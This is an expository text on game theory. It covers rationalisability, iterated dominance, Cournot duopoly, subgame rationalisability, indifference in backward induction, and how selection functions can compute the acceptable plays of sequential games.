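The procedure therefore has two versions. If conjectures may be correlated, repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies leaves exactly the rationalisable ones. If conjectures must be independent, this may leave some strategies that are not rationalisable, so one has to check directly whether each strategy is a best response to some independent conjecture. In Carol's game, the version with independent conjectures removes only M2.

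Bernheim and Pearce both required independence. Bernheim considered the objection that Ann and Bob might talk to each other first, and replied that the conversation should then be part of the game. He added that anyone who wanted to allow for informal talk beforehand could easily relax the requirement. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that independence also fits the usual idea of a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise separately.

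Newer teaching texts often allow correlated conjectures. Wolitzky (2024), in *Fundamental Solution Concepts*, lets a player's conjecture be correlated even though the players randomise independently in any mixed strategy profile. These assumptions are consistent because Carol's own uncertainty can link two choices that don't influence each other, as with the shared school or newspaper.

If correlated beliefs are allowed, Carol may divide her probability between (U, L) and (D, R) even when Ann and Bob are strangers with nothing in common. If she then learned that Ann had chosen U, she would become certain that Bob had chosen L, which is hard to defend. But independence is a substantial assumption about the players' circumstances, and it does not follow from rationality alone. The correlated version is therefore the better fit for a concept meant to capture only what rationality implies.

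### Does the order matter?

The procedure removes every unsupported strategy in each round, but this isn't necessary in finite games. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that removing strictly dominated strategies one at a time, in any order, leaves the same strategies at the end.

A strictly dominated strategy stays dominated as other strategies are eliminated. If a mixture does better than strategy s against every combination of the other players' strategies, it also does better against the combinations that remain after some of those strategies are eliminated. The mixture may itself contain eliminated strategies, but something better replaced each of them, and in a finite game this leads to a mixture of surviving strategies that still dominates s. A strategy that could be eliminated in one round can therefore still be eliminated later, so the order of elimination does not affect the result. The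 proof holds for any finite number of players, although Bernheim stated in a footnote that the order matters with more than two.

Strict elimination also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. It never removes an equilibrium strategy, because all such strategies are rationalisable, and Sun shows that it creates no new equilibria in the smaller game. If only one profile survives, that profile is the game's only equilibrium.

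Weak dominance is different, as Osborne and Rubinstein show with a small game.

| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Ann: B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If T is eliminated first, Bob gets 1 from R in both remaining rows but 0 from L if Ann plays B, so R weakly dominates L. Eliminating L then leaves Ann with 2 and Bob with 1. If B is eliminated first instead, Bob gets 1 from L in both remaining rows but 0 from R if Ann plays T, so R is eliminated and both players get 1. If T and B are eliminated together, Bob is indifferent between L and R, and both remain.

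A strategy can stop being weakly dominated as other strategies are eliminated, because the dominance may depend on a single opposing strategy. T is worse than M only against R. If R is eliminated first, T and M are equally good and there is no longer any reason to remove T. Bernheim objected that it is unclear why players should exclude a strategy that would have survived if it had been considered later.

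A common rule is to remove every weakly dominated strategy of every player in each round. This gives a single set of surviving strategies, which is sometimes small. In one of Sun's examples, two players each name a whole number from 0 to 100. If the numbers add up to 100 or less, each player receives the number they named. Otherwise, the player with the lower number receives that number and the other receives the rest of the 100, or each receives 50 if the numbers are equal. The first round removes every number up to 50, later rounds remove 100, 99 and so on, and both players end up naming 51 and receiving 50.

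The rule only stipulates the order, however, and the reasoning behind it remains awkward. Ann has a reason to avoid a weakly dominated strategy only if she thinks every case has some chance of occurring, but in the next round she must treat some of those cases as impossible. Strict dominance avoids this conflict because a strictly dominated strategy is a mistake whether or not she rules anything out.

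In infinite games, the result of eliminating even strictly dominated strategies can depend on the procedure. In another of Sun's examples, a single player names any number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Every number is strictly dominated, because a higher one is always available. Suppose the player discards everything except 0.3. If discarded numbers still count as alternatives, 0.3 is eliminated too, and nothing survives. If they do not count, 0.3 survives, as would any other number the player had kept instead. Apt notes that Bernheim's version of the procedure compares strategies with all those in the original game, whereas Pearce's compares them only with those that remain. The two versions agree in finite games. Apt also cites an infinite two-player game, constructed by the economist Barton Lipman, in which a further round after infinitely many still removes something.

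### Competing firms

Many infinite games cause no such trouble. One of the oldest models in economics, which Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, is an example. Firms choose how much to produce without knowing the others' choices, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose that price minus the cost of producing one unit equals 1 minus total output. A firm that produces q and expects its rivals to produce x in total then has an expected profit of

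q(1 − q − x), which is highest at q = (1 − x)/2.

Only the expected total x matters to the firm, so it makes no difference here whether conjectures may be correlated.

Suppose two firms can each produce any quantity from 0 to 1. A firm that expects its rival to produce nothing should produce 1/2, and a firm that expects its rival to produce 1 should produce nothing. No conjecture about the rival's output justifies producing more than 1/2, so the first round eliminates those quantities. In the second round, each firm knows that its rival will produce at most 1/2, so it should produce at least 1/4. In the third, each firm knows that its rival will produce at least 1/4, so it should produce at most 3/8.

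| | Lowest output left | Highest output left |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 0 | 1 |
| **After round 1** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **After round 2** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **After round 3** | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| **After round 4** | 5/16 | 3/8 |

The range halves each round and closes in on 1/3. At 1/3 each firm produces its best response to the other, so this is also the Nash equilibrium. Common belief in rationality is enough to get the firms there without any agreement or convention.

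Eliminating dominated strategies gives the same result. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends Pearce's lemma from finite games to games with compact strategy sets, such as the range of outputs here. In Cournot's model, a firm's profit rises with its own output up to a single peak and then falls. *Pure strategy dominance with quasiconcave utility functions* proves that in games of this kind, any strategy that is never a best response is dominated by a pure strategy, so there is no need to check mixed ones. For instance, producing 1/2 is better than producing any larger amount, whatever the rival does.

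With three firms, the first round again removes every output above 1/2, but the second removes nothing. Two rivals that each produce up to 1/2 can together produce any total from 0 to 1. Every output from 0 to 1/2 is a best response to some total in that range, so all of these outputs survive. A firm can justify producing q by expecting each rival to produce 1/2 − q, and a rival can justify 1/2 − q by expecting each of the others to produce q.

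In equilibrium, each firm produces 1/4, but rational firms may end up far from this output. If each of them expects the other two to produce nothing, each produces 1/2. Total output is then 1.5, the price is 0.5 below cost, and each firm loses 0.25. Bernheim accepted that such extreme outputs rest on extreme and perhaps improbable conjectures.

The results for two firms and three differ because a firm reacts more strongly to two rivals than to one. If a single rival's expected output rises by some amount, the firm's best response falls by half that amount, so disagreements about output shrink from one round to the next. If two rivals' expected outputs both rise by that amount, the best response falls by the full amount, and the disagreements do not shrink.

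The same thing happens if the firms do not reason about each other and each responds every year to what the others produced the year before. Two firms approach 1/3 from any starting point, but three firms that all start at 0.1 alternate between 0.4 and 0.1 for ever. Bernheim proved that this kind of adjustment always brings players close to rationalisable strategies in games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, even when it never brings them to an equilibrium. He also showed that, where best responses vary smoothly, a continuum of strategies is rationalisable unless the equilibrium is unique and the adjustment leads to it from every starting point. He regarded these conditions as very demanding, and expected that rationality alone would usually leave many possibilities open.

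## Profiles acceptable under some hypothesis about later players

Rationalisability alone does not rule out the empty threat in the entry game. Staying out and fighting form a Nash equilibrium, as do entering and accommodating, so every strategy in the game is rationalisable.

Fighting survives because the monopolist does not expect to have to fight. In a game with perfect information, players can work out the best move at each point of the tree separately, including points they do not expect to reach.

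### Shortening the tree

Bernheim applied Selten's idea of subgame perfection to conjectures. A strategy is subgame rationalisable if, in every subgame, it is a best response to what the player expects of the others. The strategies she expects must also be best responses, in every subgame, to what she thinks the others expect, and so on. The players' conjectures can still differ or be wrong. But the rival can no longer expect a price war, because fighting is not a best response once entry has happened.

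Bernheim then proved that if the game has perfect information and no player is indifferent between any two end points, each player has only one subgame rationalisable strategy. Together, these strategies form the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

A longer version of the entry game shows why. In it, the rival can either withdraw or hold on once a price war has begun.

| How the game ends | Rival | Monopolist |
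|---|---|---|
| **The rival stays out** | 1 | 5 |
| **Entry, and the monopolist accommodates** | 2 | 2 |
| **Entry, a price war, and the rival withdraws** | −1 | 4 |
| **Entry, a price war, and the rival holds on** | −2 | 0 |

The rival withdraws at the last decision point, because −1 is better than −2. Nobody moves afterwards, so this choice does not depend on any conjecture. Both firms can work this out, and each knows that the other can, so they can treat the price war as an end point with payoffs of −1 and 4. This makes the tree one move shorter.

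The monopolist now makes the last choice in the shortened tree, and it fights because that gives it 4 rather than 2. Entry would therefore give the rival −1, so the rival stays out and gets 1. The extra move has made the threat to fight credible. Each step had only one best choice, so two players could not have expected different things.

Bernheim found the result remarkable. He had argued that expecting equilibrium is in general a psychological hypothesis, yet in this large class of games equilibrium follows from rationality and what he called a weak plausibility condition. However, the condition requires players to keep expecting sensible choices from someone who has just made a move they thought no sensible player would make.

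### When a player is indifferent

If payoffs were drawn at random, ties would almost never occur, and many ties are harmless. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) requires only that there are no relevant ties, which is a weaker assumption than no ties at all. A tie is relevant if the indifferent player has a decision point from which the game can still reach both tied end points.

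Relevant ties are common in practice, because people often choose between options that matter to others but not to themselves. Suppose Ann has money to invest. If she keeps it (move b), she gets 2 and Bob gets nothing. If she hires Bob to invest it (move a), he earns a flat fee of 1 and picks one of two funds. One fund leaves Ann with 3, and the other leaves her with 0.

| Play | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
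| **b** | 2 | 0 |
| **a, then high** | 3 | 1 |
| **a, then low** | 0 | 1 |

A very small change to Bob's payoffs would break the tie, but Megiddo (2023) argues in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* that a change too small to matter to the indifferent player can matter a great deal to everyone else. If Bob gets an extra 0.001 from the low fund, he picks it and Ann should keep her money. If he gets the extra 0.001 from the high fund, she should hire him. The adjusted game does not approximate the original, because the change determines which fund Bob picks, and Ann is unsure of that in the original game.

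Backward induction can still proceed, with one run for each way of breaking the tie. The tutorial proves that these runs together produce exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. Ann hires Bob if he would pick the high fund and keeps the money if he would pick the low fund. Neither run produces the play in which Ann hires Bob and ends up with 0, because each run uses the same tie-break for what Bob does and what Ann expects him to do.

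Yet that play does not require a mistake in anyone's reasoning. Ann hires Bob because she expects him to pick the high fund, and Bob, who has no reason to prefer either, picks the low one. Both strategies are subgame rationalisable. (If Bob randomises and picks the high fund at least two thirds of the time, hiring him is part of an equilibrium in which Ann sometimes gets 0. But she then knows the odds and is merely unlucky.)

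### The plausible hypothesis

Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, give a definition that covers such plays. They state it for selection functions, rules that take the outcome of each available move and return the moves a player finds acceptable. For players who maximise their own payoffs in a two-round game, the definition works as follows.

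Player 1 chooses a move x, and player 2 has a strategy σ that gives a reply σ(x′) to every move x′ that player 1 could make. The profile (x, σ) is acceptable if

1. σ(x′) is a best move for player 2 after every x′, and
2. there is a rule τ, which also gives a best move for player 2 after every x′, such that u₁(x, τ(x)) ≥ u₁(x′, τ(x′)) for every x′.

The strategy σ is what player 2 would really do, and τ is what player 1 supposes player 2 would do. Bolt and colleagues describe τ as a plausible hypothesis about how later players will behave. Player 2 must be able to play τ rationally, but need not actually play it. They call the profile "rational", although "acceptable" is harder to confuse with the rationality of a single player. The subgame-perfect equilibria are the acceptable profiles for which τ can be σ itself, so that player 1's hypothesis is correct.

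All four profiles of the investment game are acceptable.

| Profile | Hypothesis that supports Ann's move | Ann gets | Subgame perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a, high** | high | 3 | yes |
| **a, low** | high | 0 | no |
| **b, high** | low | 2 | no |
| **b, low** | low | 2 | yes |

Ann is wrong about Bob in two of these profiles. In one, she keeps her money although he would have picked the high fund. She never finds out she was wrong, and the play is the same as in an equilibrium. In the other, she hires him and gets 0, which reveals her mistake.

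With two rounds, the definition allows new combinations of strategies, but every acceptable strategy already belongs to some subgame-perfect equilibrium. An acceptable first move forms such an equilibrium with the rule τ that supports it, and an acceptable strategy of player 2 forms one with player 1's best response to it. If player 1 is indifferent whenever player 2 is, no new play can arise either, because player 1's payoffs are then the same under every hypothesis.

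### Best case against worst case

Trying every hypothesis in turn would be slow. If player 1 has ten moves and player 2 has two equally good replies to each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. Fortunately, player 1 needs to know only the best and worst that could follow each move. Let B(x) be the set of payoffs that player 1 could get after x if player 2 replies with a best move. Then x is acceptable exactly when

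max B(x) ≥ min B(x′) for every alternative x′.

To see why, suppose first that some hypothesis τ supports x. Under τ, x gives player 1 at most max B(x), and each alternative x′ gives at least min B(x′). Since x does at least as well as x′ under τ, max B(x) ≥ min B(x′).

For the other direction, Bolt and colleagues construct a hypothesis τ in one of their proofs. From player 2's best replies to each move, τ selects the one that is best for player 1 if the move is x, and the one that is worst for player 1 otherwise. Player 2 could therefore rationally follow τ. If the inequality holds, x is a best move for player 1 under τ.

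In the investment game, both of Ann's moves pass, because keeping her money brings her 2, while hiring Bob could bring her as much as 3 or, with the low fund, 0. If the low fund left her with 2.50 instead, keeping the money would fail, because hiring Bob would guarantee her more than 2.

The rule τ is a point belief, since player 1 acts as if certain of it. Allowing player 1 to spread probability over several such rules makes no further moves acceptable. Whatever the probabilities, the expected payoff of x is an average of numbers in B(x), so it is at most max B(x). Likewise, the expected payoff of x′ is at least min B(x′). So if x is a best response to the probabilistic hypothesis, it passes the test, and the constructed rule also supports it.

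Doubt mattered in simultaneous games. Ann could justify a safe strategy worth 2, rather than a risky one worth 3 or 0, only if she was unsure what Bob would do. Now suppose that Bob sees her choice before he moves and is indifferent between his replies. His reply can depend on her choice, so Ann can be certain that he would answer either risky choice with the move that gives her 0, which makes the safe choice best.

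Dominance is also simpler here. In a payoff table, a mixture can strictly dominate a strategy that no pure strategy dominates. But a move that passes this test is a best response to some hypothesis, so no mixture of other moves can do better under every hypothesis.

### From the last round backwards

For longer games, Bolt and colleagues build a set of strategies one round at a time. A different player moves in each round, and a play that ends early can be padded with moves that have no effect.

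The procedure starts with the last round and keeps every strategy that chooses a best move after every possible history. In the round before, it keeps each strategy whose move, after every possible history, is best under some combination of the kept last-round strategies. It continues in this way back to the first round, drawing the hypotheses about later players from the strategies kept for later rounds. The result is the largest set in which later strategies in the set support each earlier one.

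This resembles the largest family of mutually supporting strategy sets in a simultaneous game, except that here strategies are supported only by strategies in later rounds. A strategy in round 3 never depends on one in round 2, so a single pass of elimination from the end of the game is enough.

A three-round example shows how far the acceptable plays can be from equilibrium. Ann can play b, which ends the game, or a. If she plays a, Bob can stop the game or let Carol choose between left and right. Carol gets the same payoff either way.

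| Play | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **a, stop** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **a, pass, left** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **a, pass, right** | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Carol is indifferent, so both of her strategies stay. Bob can justify passing by supposing that Carol would go left, which gives him 2 instead of 1. He can justify stopping by supposing that she would go right, because passing would then give him 0. So both of his strategies also stay. Ann can justify b by supposing that Bob would stop. To justify a, she has to suppose that Bob would pass and Carol would then go right, which gives Ann 3.

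All four plays are therefore acceptable, but the hypothesis behind a is peculiar. Bob passes only if he expects Carol to go left, so Ann must think he is wrong about Carol. The definition permits this because it requires only that each later strategy have some support of its own, not that the later players agree. Ann was in the same position at the corners of Bernheim's four-strategy game, where she thought Bob was rational but mistaken about her.

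A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such disagreement. Bob passes if Carol would go left and stops if she would go right, and a gives Ann 0 in both cases. Even if the players randomise, Bob passes only if Carol would go left with probability at least one half, and a is then worth at most 1.5 to Ann. Ann therefore plays b in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. So with three rounds, even an individual acceptable strategy may not belong to any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

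This example is also an exception to a claim by Catonini and Penta (2024) in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*. They study backward rationalisability, which keeps the strategies that players can justify while always believing that the others will be rational from then on. They state that backward rationalisability leaves the same strategies as subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with known payoffs and perfect information. That is true without relevant ties, but here Ann's move a is backward rationalisable because each strategy she expects from Bob and Carol is rational from that point on.

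When each player moves in only one round, the construction leaves exactly the strategies that are subgame rationalisable in Bernheim's sense. His systems of beliefs also let Ann expect one thing of Carol while thinking that Bob expects another. The construction lets a player choose a separate hypothesis after each history, but this allows no further strategies, because different histories lead to different parts of the tree and a single strategy for each later player can combine all those hypotheses.

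The same procedure applies to the earlier tree, in which Ann chooses a or b, Bob replies, and Ann may move again, if one treats Ann at her second move as a separate player with the same payoffs. Because she is indifferent there, Bob can justify answering b with either e or f. Ann therefore can't be sure whether b will give her 3 or 1, so she can justify either choosing b or taking the 2 she gets from a. The procedure excludes only Bob's answering a with d. Backward induction leads only to a followed by c or to b followed by e, but this procedure also accepts b, f, h, in which Bob gives up a certain 1 in the hope of 2 and gets 0.

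### Is one favourable hypothesis enough?

Bolt (2019), in *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory*, uses two small games to defend accepting a move if it turns out well under at least one hypothesis, a standard that may seem too permissive. In one of them, player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then decides whether player 1 gets 1 or −1. Player 2 always gets 0. Player 1 cares a great deal about the reply but cannot predict it, so, in Bolt's words, she "shrugs and guesses". Both moves are acceptable, and it is hard to see what argument could exclude only one of them.

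The second game changes only what happens after player 1 goes right. One reply now gives player 1 a payoff of 2, the highest in the game, and player 2 a payoff of −10. The other reply gives player 1 −2 and player 2 0. Player 2 will choose the second reply because its payoff is higher by 10. Going right therefore gives player 1 −2, which is less than the lowest payoff from going left, −1, so only left is acceptable. Player 1 can assume a favourable reply only when the later player has no incentive to choose a different one.

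Bolt argues that player 1 cannot assign probabilities to the tied replies and so has no expected payoff to maximise. Bernheim, following Savage, holds instead that a rational player always has some conjecture. The disagreement does not affect which moves are acceptable, since probabilistic hypotheses support the same ones, but it does affect how reasonable a particular choice looks. In the investment game, hiring Bob is a best response only if Ann gives the high fund a probability of at least 2/3. If the low fund would cost her 1,000 instead of leaving her with 0, the probability must be at least 1002/1003, or about 0.999. Hiring him is still acceptable, though few people would be that sure of what Bob will choose when he is indifferent between the funds.

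The standard also permits weakly dominated moves. If the high fund left Ann with only 2, hiring Bob could never be better than keeping her money and might be much worse. Hiring him would still meet the standard, because she could be certain that he would pick the high fund.

A cautious player might instead choose the move with the best worst case, which in the investment game means keeping the money. That rule is too strict to be a requirement of rationality, because under it Ann would have to keep her 2 even if the funds paid 1,000,000 and 1.99.

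The standard is easier to defend as a way to identify mistakes than as advice. *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2014) describes players who have beliefs about what may happen after each move but assign no probabilities. A player's choice is irrational only if she believes that another available move guarantees her a higher payoff. Bonanno's procedure deletes such choices, starting from the last moves and working backwards, which amounts to much the same comparison of best and worst cases. On this account, Ann can think that Bob may pick either fund, without settling on a favourable guess. Hiring him is not a mistake, because keeping the money does not guarantee more than he might earn for her.

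A stricter standard requires some reason to expect one tied reply over another. Megiddo looks for this reason in the other players' payoffs. A player with several equally good moves is friendly if they choose the one that is best for the other player. In Megiddo's example, Ann goes left or right, and Bob then decides whether she gets 1 or 0. Whatever he decides, Bob gets 0 if she went left and 1 if she went right. All four plays are acceptable. But if Bob follows tit-for-tat, he gives Ann 1 for the friendly move, right, and 0 for left. Her only best response is then to go right, and both get 1.

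Bob would benefit from announcing tit-for-tat before Ann moves. If he were friendly whatever she did, she would get 1 either way and have no reason to go right. But once she has moved, his payoff is the same whatever he does, so he neither gains nor loses by following tit-for-tat. Expecting him to follow it is therefore another psychological hypothesis, although it may be a good one among people who reward kindness.

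Tit-for-tat also complicates the shortening of the tree. In ordinary backward induction, the best choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. Under tit-for-tat, Bob's reply also depends on what Ann turned down. Megiddo therefore suggests recording two tentative choices, one for if the other player has been friendly and one for if they have not, and deciding later which case applies.

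Even then, some ties remain. In a three-stage version, Bob first chooses which of two such games to play. If he follows tit-for-tat afterwards, Ann gets 2 in one game and 1 in the other, while he gets 1 in both. She could threaten to be unfriendly if he picks the game that is worse for her, but the threat is not credible, because she would lose the 1 she could still get by carrying it out. Bob's first choice therefore remains a tie unless Ann did something earlier that gives him a reason to favour her.

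## Computing acceptable plays with selection functions

Bolt and colleagues arrived at acceptable profiles by asking whether a method that finds one subgame-perfect equilibrium could be extended to find them all. The method uses selection functions, which describe how a player chooses among moves when they can foresee the outcomes. It works smoothly unless a player is indifferent between two moves.

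### Choosing a petrol station

Escardó and Oliva, in *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, introduce the idea with a driver who needs petrol. The driver looks at the price at each station and picks the cheapest. If the prices change, the driver may go elsewhere, but the rule for choosing stays the same. A selection function is a rule of this kind. Let X be the set of available moves and R the set of possible outcomes. A function from X to R assigns an outcome to each move, as a price list does. A selection function takes any such list and returns a move, so it is a function of type

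(X → R) → X.

Now suppose the driver chooses only the station. The owner of both stations then chooses the fuel and wants to sell the most expensive one.

| | Regular | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Station A** | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| **Station B** | 1.60 | 1.70 |

Escardó and Oliva define a product that combines the two players' selection functions into one for the whole game. Let ε be the driver's selection function, δ the owner's, and q(x, y) the price of fuel y at station x. Then

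- r(x) = δ(q(x, −)) is the owner's reply to station x, where q(x, −) is the price list at that station;
- a = ε(x ↦ q(x, r(x))) is the driver's choice, given what each station would end up costing;
- (ε ⊗ δ)(q) = (a, r(a)) is the resulting play.

The owner would sell premium at either station, so A would cost the driver 1.90 and B 1.70. The product returns station B and premium. If the driver could also choose the fuel, both selection functions would minimise the price, and the product would return station A and regular.

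This is backward induction written as a formula. It applies to an ordinary game when each outcome is a list of payoffs, one for each player, and each player's selection function returns a move that maximises that player's own payoff. For longer games, the product combines the last two rounds, then combines the round before with the result, and so on back to the start. Escardó and Oliva prove that this gives the play of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The full strategies come from applying the product to the rest of the game after each possible sequence of moves and taking the first move it returns.

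The players need not maximise anything. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (Escardó and Oliva, 2022) treats a chess puzzle as an eight-round game. The puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none can capture another. Each selection function searches for a square that allows the puzzle to be completed.

The formula also translates directly into a computer program. *Finding optimal strategies in sequential games with the novel selection monad* (Hartmann, 2018) uses it to play Connect Four and simplified chess endgames and to solve Sudoku. But the program has to explore every possible move. Hartmann counts more than 4.5 trillion possibilities for Connect Four alone, so in practice a program may have to limit how many moves ahead it looks.

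### Several acceptable replies

A selection function returns a single move, so it must break every tie. In the investment game, Ann gets 2 if she keeps her money. If she hires Bob, she gets 3 when he picks the high fund and 0 when he picks the low one, and Bob is indifferent between the two. If Bob's selection function returns the high fund, the product of the selection functions returns the play in which Ann hires Bob and he picks that fund. If it returns the low fund, the product returns the play in which Ann keeps her money. Both are plays of subgame-perfect equilibria, but a single run returns only one of them.

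The obvious remedy is to let a selection function return every move the player finds acceptable. For a player who maximises payoffs, that means all the moves tied for the highest payoff. But Ann's selection function needs one outcome for each of her moves, and hiring Bob now has two possible outcomes. Something has to join them into a single value. The joining rule must not depend on the order in which the outcomes are listed or on repetitions, and it must leave a single outcome unchanged. Taking the maximum is one such rule. With a joining rule, written ⋁, the two-player product becomes

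- f(x) = δ(q(x, −)), the set of replies that player 2 accepts after x;
- V(x) = ⋁ { q(x, y) : y in f(x) }, the joined value of x;
- (ε ⊗ δ)(q) = all plays (x, y) with x in ε(V) and y in f(x).

The joining rule makes a large difference. With the maximum, Ann evaluates hiring Bob as if he would certainly pick the high fund, and with the minimum, as if he would certainly pick the low one. The union keeps the whole set of outcomes, so Ann needs a way to choose between sets. For this, Bolt and colleagues use the strict-dominance selection function, which discards a move only if the worst payoff from some other move is higher than the best payoff from this one.

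| Joining rule | Value of a to Ann | Value of b to Ann | Plays returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 3 | 2 | a, high; a, low |
| **Minimum** | 0 | 2 | b |
| **Union, with strict dominance** | {0, 3} | {2} | a, high; a, low; b |

Two plays are subgame-perfect in pure strategies: a followed by high, and b. None of the three versions returns exactly these two. The maximum omits b and adds a followed by low, in which Ann gets 0. The minimum omits a followed by high. The union includes both but also adds a followed by low.

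A different joining rule would not help, because the product pairs every first move it keeps with every reply that Bob accepts after it. Bob accepts both funds, so any version that returns a followed by high must also return a followed by low.

### Witnessing and upwards closed

A play is acceptable if Ann's move is best under some hypothesis about Bob and Bob's reply is best for him. All three versions return only acceptable plays, but only the union returns all of them. Bolt and colleagues trace the difference to two properties of player 1's selection function.

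Suppose each move x could lead to any outcome in a finite set S(x). A hypothesis picks one outcome from each of these sets.

- A selection function is *witnessing* if, whenever player 1 accepts a move on the basis of the joined values, there is some hypothesis under which player 1 would accept it.
- It is *upwards closed* if, whenever player 1 would accept a move under some hypothesis, player 1 also accepts it on the basis of the joined values.

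Maximising is witnessing when the joining rule is the maximum, because the joined value of each move is one of its possible outcomes. So the hypothesis that every move turns out as well as possible supports whatever Ann chooses. But maximising with this rule is not upwards closed, because Ann would keep her money if she supposed that Bob would pick the low fund, and the joined values of 3 and 2 do not reflect that possibility.

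Conversely, a selection function can be upwards closed but not witnessing. Bolt and colleagues describe a player with a favourite move, who accepts any other move only if it has the top outcome. This outcome is the join of two lower outcomes that cannot be ranked against each other. One can read it as suspense about which of the two will occur. A player who likes suspense accepts a move with this joined value, but every hypothesis removes the suspense, so none supports the move.

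In two-round games, the product returns only acceptable plays, whatever player 2 is like, exactly when player 1's selection function is witnessing. It returns all the acceptable plays exactly when that function is upwards closed. The definitions imply that each property is sufficient, since the sets S(x) are the outcomes of the replies that player 2 accepts. To show that each is necessary, Bolt and colleagues take a selection function that lacks the property and build a player 2 whose accepted replies make the corresponding guarantee fail.

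The strict-dominance selection function has both properties. It compares the best case for one move with the worst case for another, which is the previous section's test for acceptable moves. When every move has only one possible outcome, it reduces to ordinary maximisation.

### Why the subgame-perfect plays are out of reach

Bolt and colleagues conclude that only a constant selection function for player 1 makes the product return exactly the subgame-perfect plays in every game. A constant function accepts the same moves whatever their outcomes, so the player it describes is indifferent to all outcomes.

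Their proof generalises the problem with the investment game. Suppose that player 1 accepts a move x when a list p₁ gives the outcomes of the moves, but rejects it when p₂ does. Let player 2 decide which list applies. After x, player 2 accepts either list, and after any other move player 2 accepts only p₁.

If player 2 would choose p₁ after every move, player 1 accepts x, so x followed by p₁ is a subgame-perfect play. The product must therefore keep x, but then it also returns x followed by p₂, because player 2 accepts p₂ too. The proof is complete if this second play is not subgame perfect.

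That last step works if the two lists differ only in the outcome of x. Player 1 correctly expects p₂ after x and p₁ after any other move, so in that case player 1 faces the list p₂ and rejects x. If the lists also differ elsewhere, player 1 faces a mixture of the two and might accept x. The argument therefore shows only that whether player 1 accepts a move cannot depend on that move's own outcome, which is slightly weaker than the stated theorem.

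Some players meet this condition without being indifferent. Let the outcomes be 0 and 1, joined by maximum, and consider a player who always accepts left, and accepts right only when left would lead to 1. The product accepts right if some acceptable reply to left leads to 1. A subgame-perfect play can begin with right in exactly the same cases, so the two always agree. Players who maximise payoffs are not among these exceptions, because a maximiser with at least two moves will accept any given move if its payoff is high enough and reject it if its payoff is low enough.

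Despite this result, a single backward pass can find all the subgame-perfect plays in pure strategies if it tests whole plays instead of moves. At each decision point, a play survives if it gives the player who moves there at least as much as the worst surviving play after each alternative move. In the investment game, a followed by high gives Ann 3 and survives, while a followed by low gives her 0 and fails against the 2 from b. Keeping the money, b, also survives because a might give her 0. The product cannot separate the two plays that begin with a, since it accepts or rejects a as a whole.

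### When indifference does no harm

The problem arises when player 2 is indifferent between replies but player 1 is not. If player 1 is indifferent whenever player 2 is, the union version of the product returns exactly the subgame-perfect plays.

Bolt and colleagues state a looser condition, which they call coinciding indifference. Whenever player 2 accepts two replies after some move, player 1 must accept the same moves whether player 2 always gives the first reply or always gives the second. This isn't enough for equality, although they claim it is. Suppose Bob always gets 0 and Ann's payoffs are as follows.

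| | Bob: up | Bob: down |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: left** | 3 | 1 |
| **Ann: right** | 2 | 0 |

If Bob gives the same reply to both moves, Ann prefers left whichever reply it is, so the condition holds. But Bob sees her move and can answer each one differently. Ann can justify right by supposing that he would answer right with up and left with down, which gives her 2 instead of 1. If he actually answers right with down, she gets 0. That play is acceptable but not subgame perfect, because if Ann foresaw his reply, she would choose left and get at least 1.

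### More than two rounds

The results about witnessing and upwards closed selection functions extend to any fixed number of rounds. If every player before the last has a witnessing selection function, the product returns only acceptable plays. If all of these functions are upwards closed, it returns every acceptable play. With strict dominance throughout, the product therefore returns exactly the acceptable plays.

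Bolt and colleagues describe this as a sequential version of eliminating strictly dominated strategies. In the entry game, ordinary elimination removes nothing from the payoff table. The sequential version removes fighting, which is strictly dominated once the rival has entered, and leaves only entry followed by accommodation.

Joining by maximum does worse as games get longer. In the earlier three-round game, Ann can take 2 or pass to Bob, who can stop or let an indifferent Carol choose between left and right. If Bob passes, left gives Ann 0 and Bob 2, while right gives Ann 3 and Bob 0. Taking the maximum separately for each player gives Ann 3 and Bob 2, which neither of Carol's moves produces. Bob therefore passes instead of stopping for 1, and Ann passes instead of taking 2. The product returns only plays in which both pass, although Ann takes the 2 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

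The union avoids such impossible combinations, but it still lets Ann and Bob rely on different hypotheses about Carol. In another of Bolt and colleagues' examples, which amounts to a bet, Ann and then Bob decide whether to take part, and if both do, one of them will pay the other 1. Each can justify taking part by expecting to win, but no single hypothesis justifies both decisions. Ann's and Bob's selection functions are each witnessing, but their product is not, so the theorem for longer games has to impose its conditions on each player separately.

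### Probabilities, hidden moves and games without a fixed length

A set of outcomes does not record how likely each one is. If Bob chose the fund by tossing a fair coin, hiring him would be worth 1.5 to Ann on average, so she should keep her 2. The union version would still accept both moves, because it uses only the values 0 and 3. In 2022, Escardó and Oliva planned to combine selection functions with probabilities to model players who choose badly. Bolt leaves open whether replacing sets with some other structure would let a product return all the subgame-perfect plays.

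The sequential product also assumes that players see every earlier move. This fails in Bolt's example of two countries that secretly decide where to deploy their troops and then react to what they learn about each other. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, uses a different product for simultaneous moves. It returns a pair (x, y) if player 1 accepts x with y held fixed and player 2 accepts y with x held fixed. If both players maximise, these pairs are the pure-strategy Nash equilibria.

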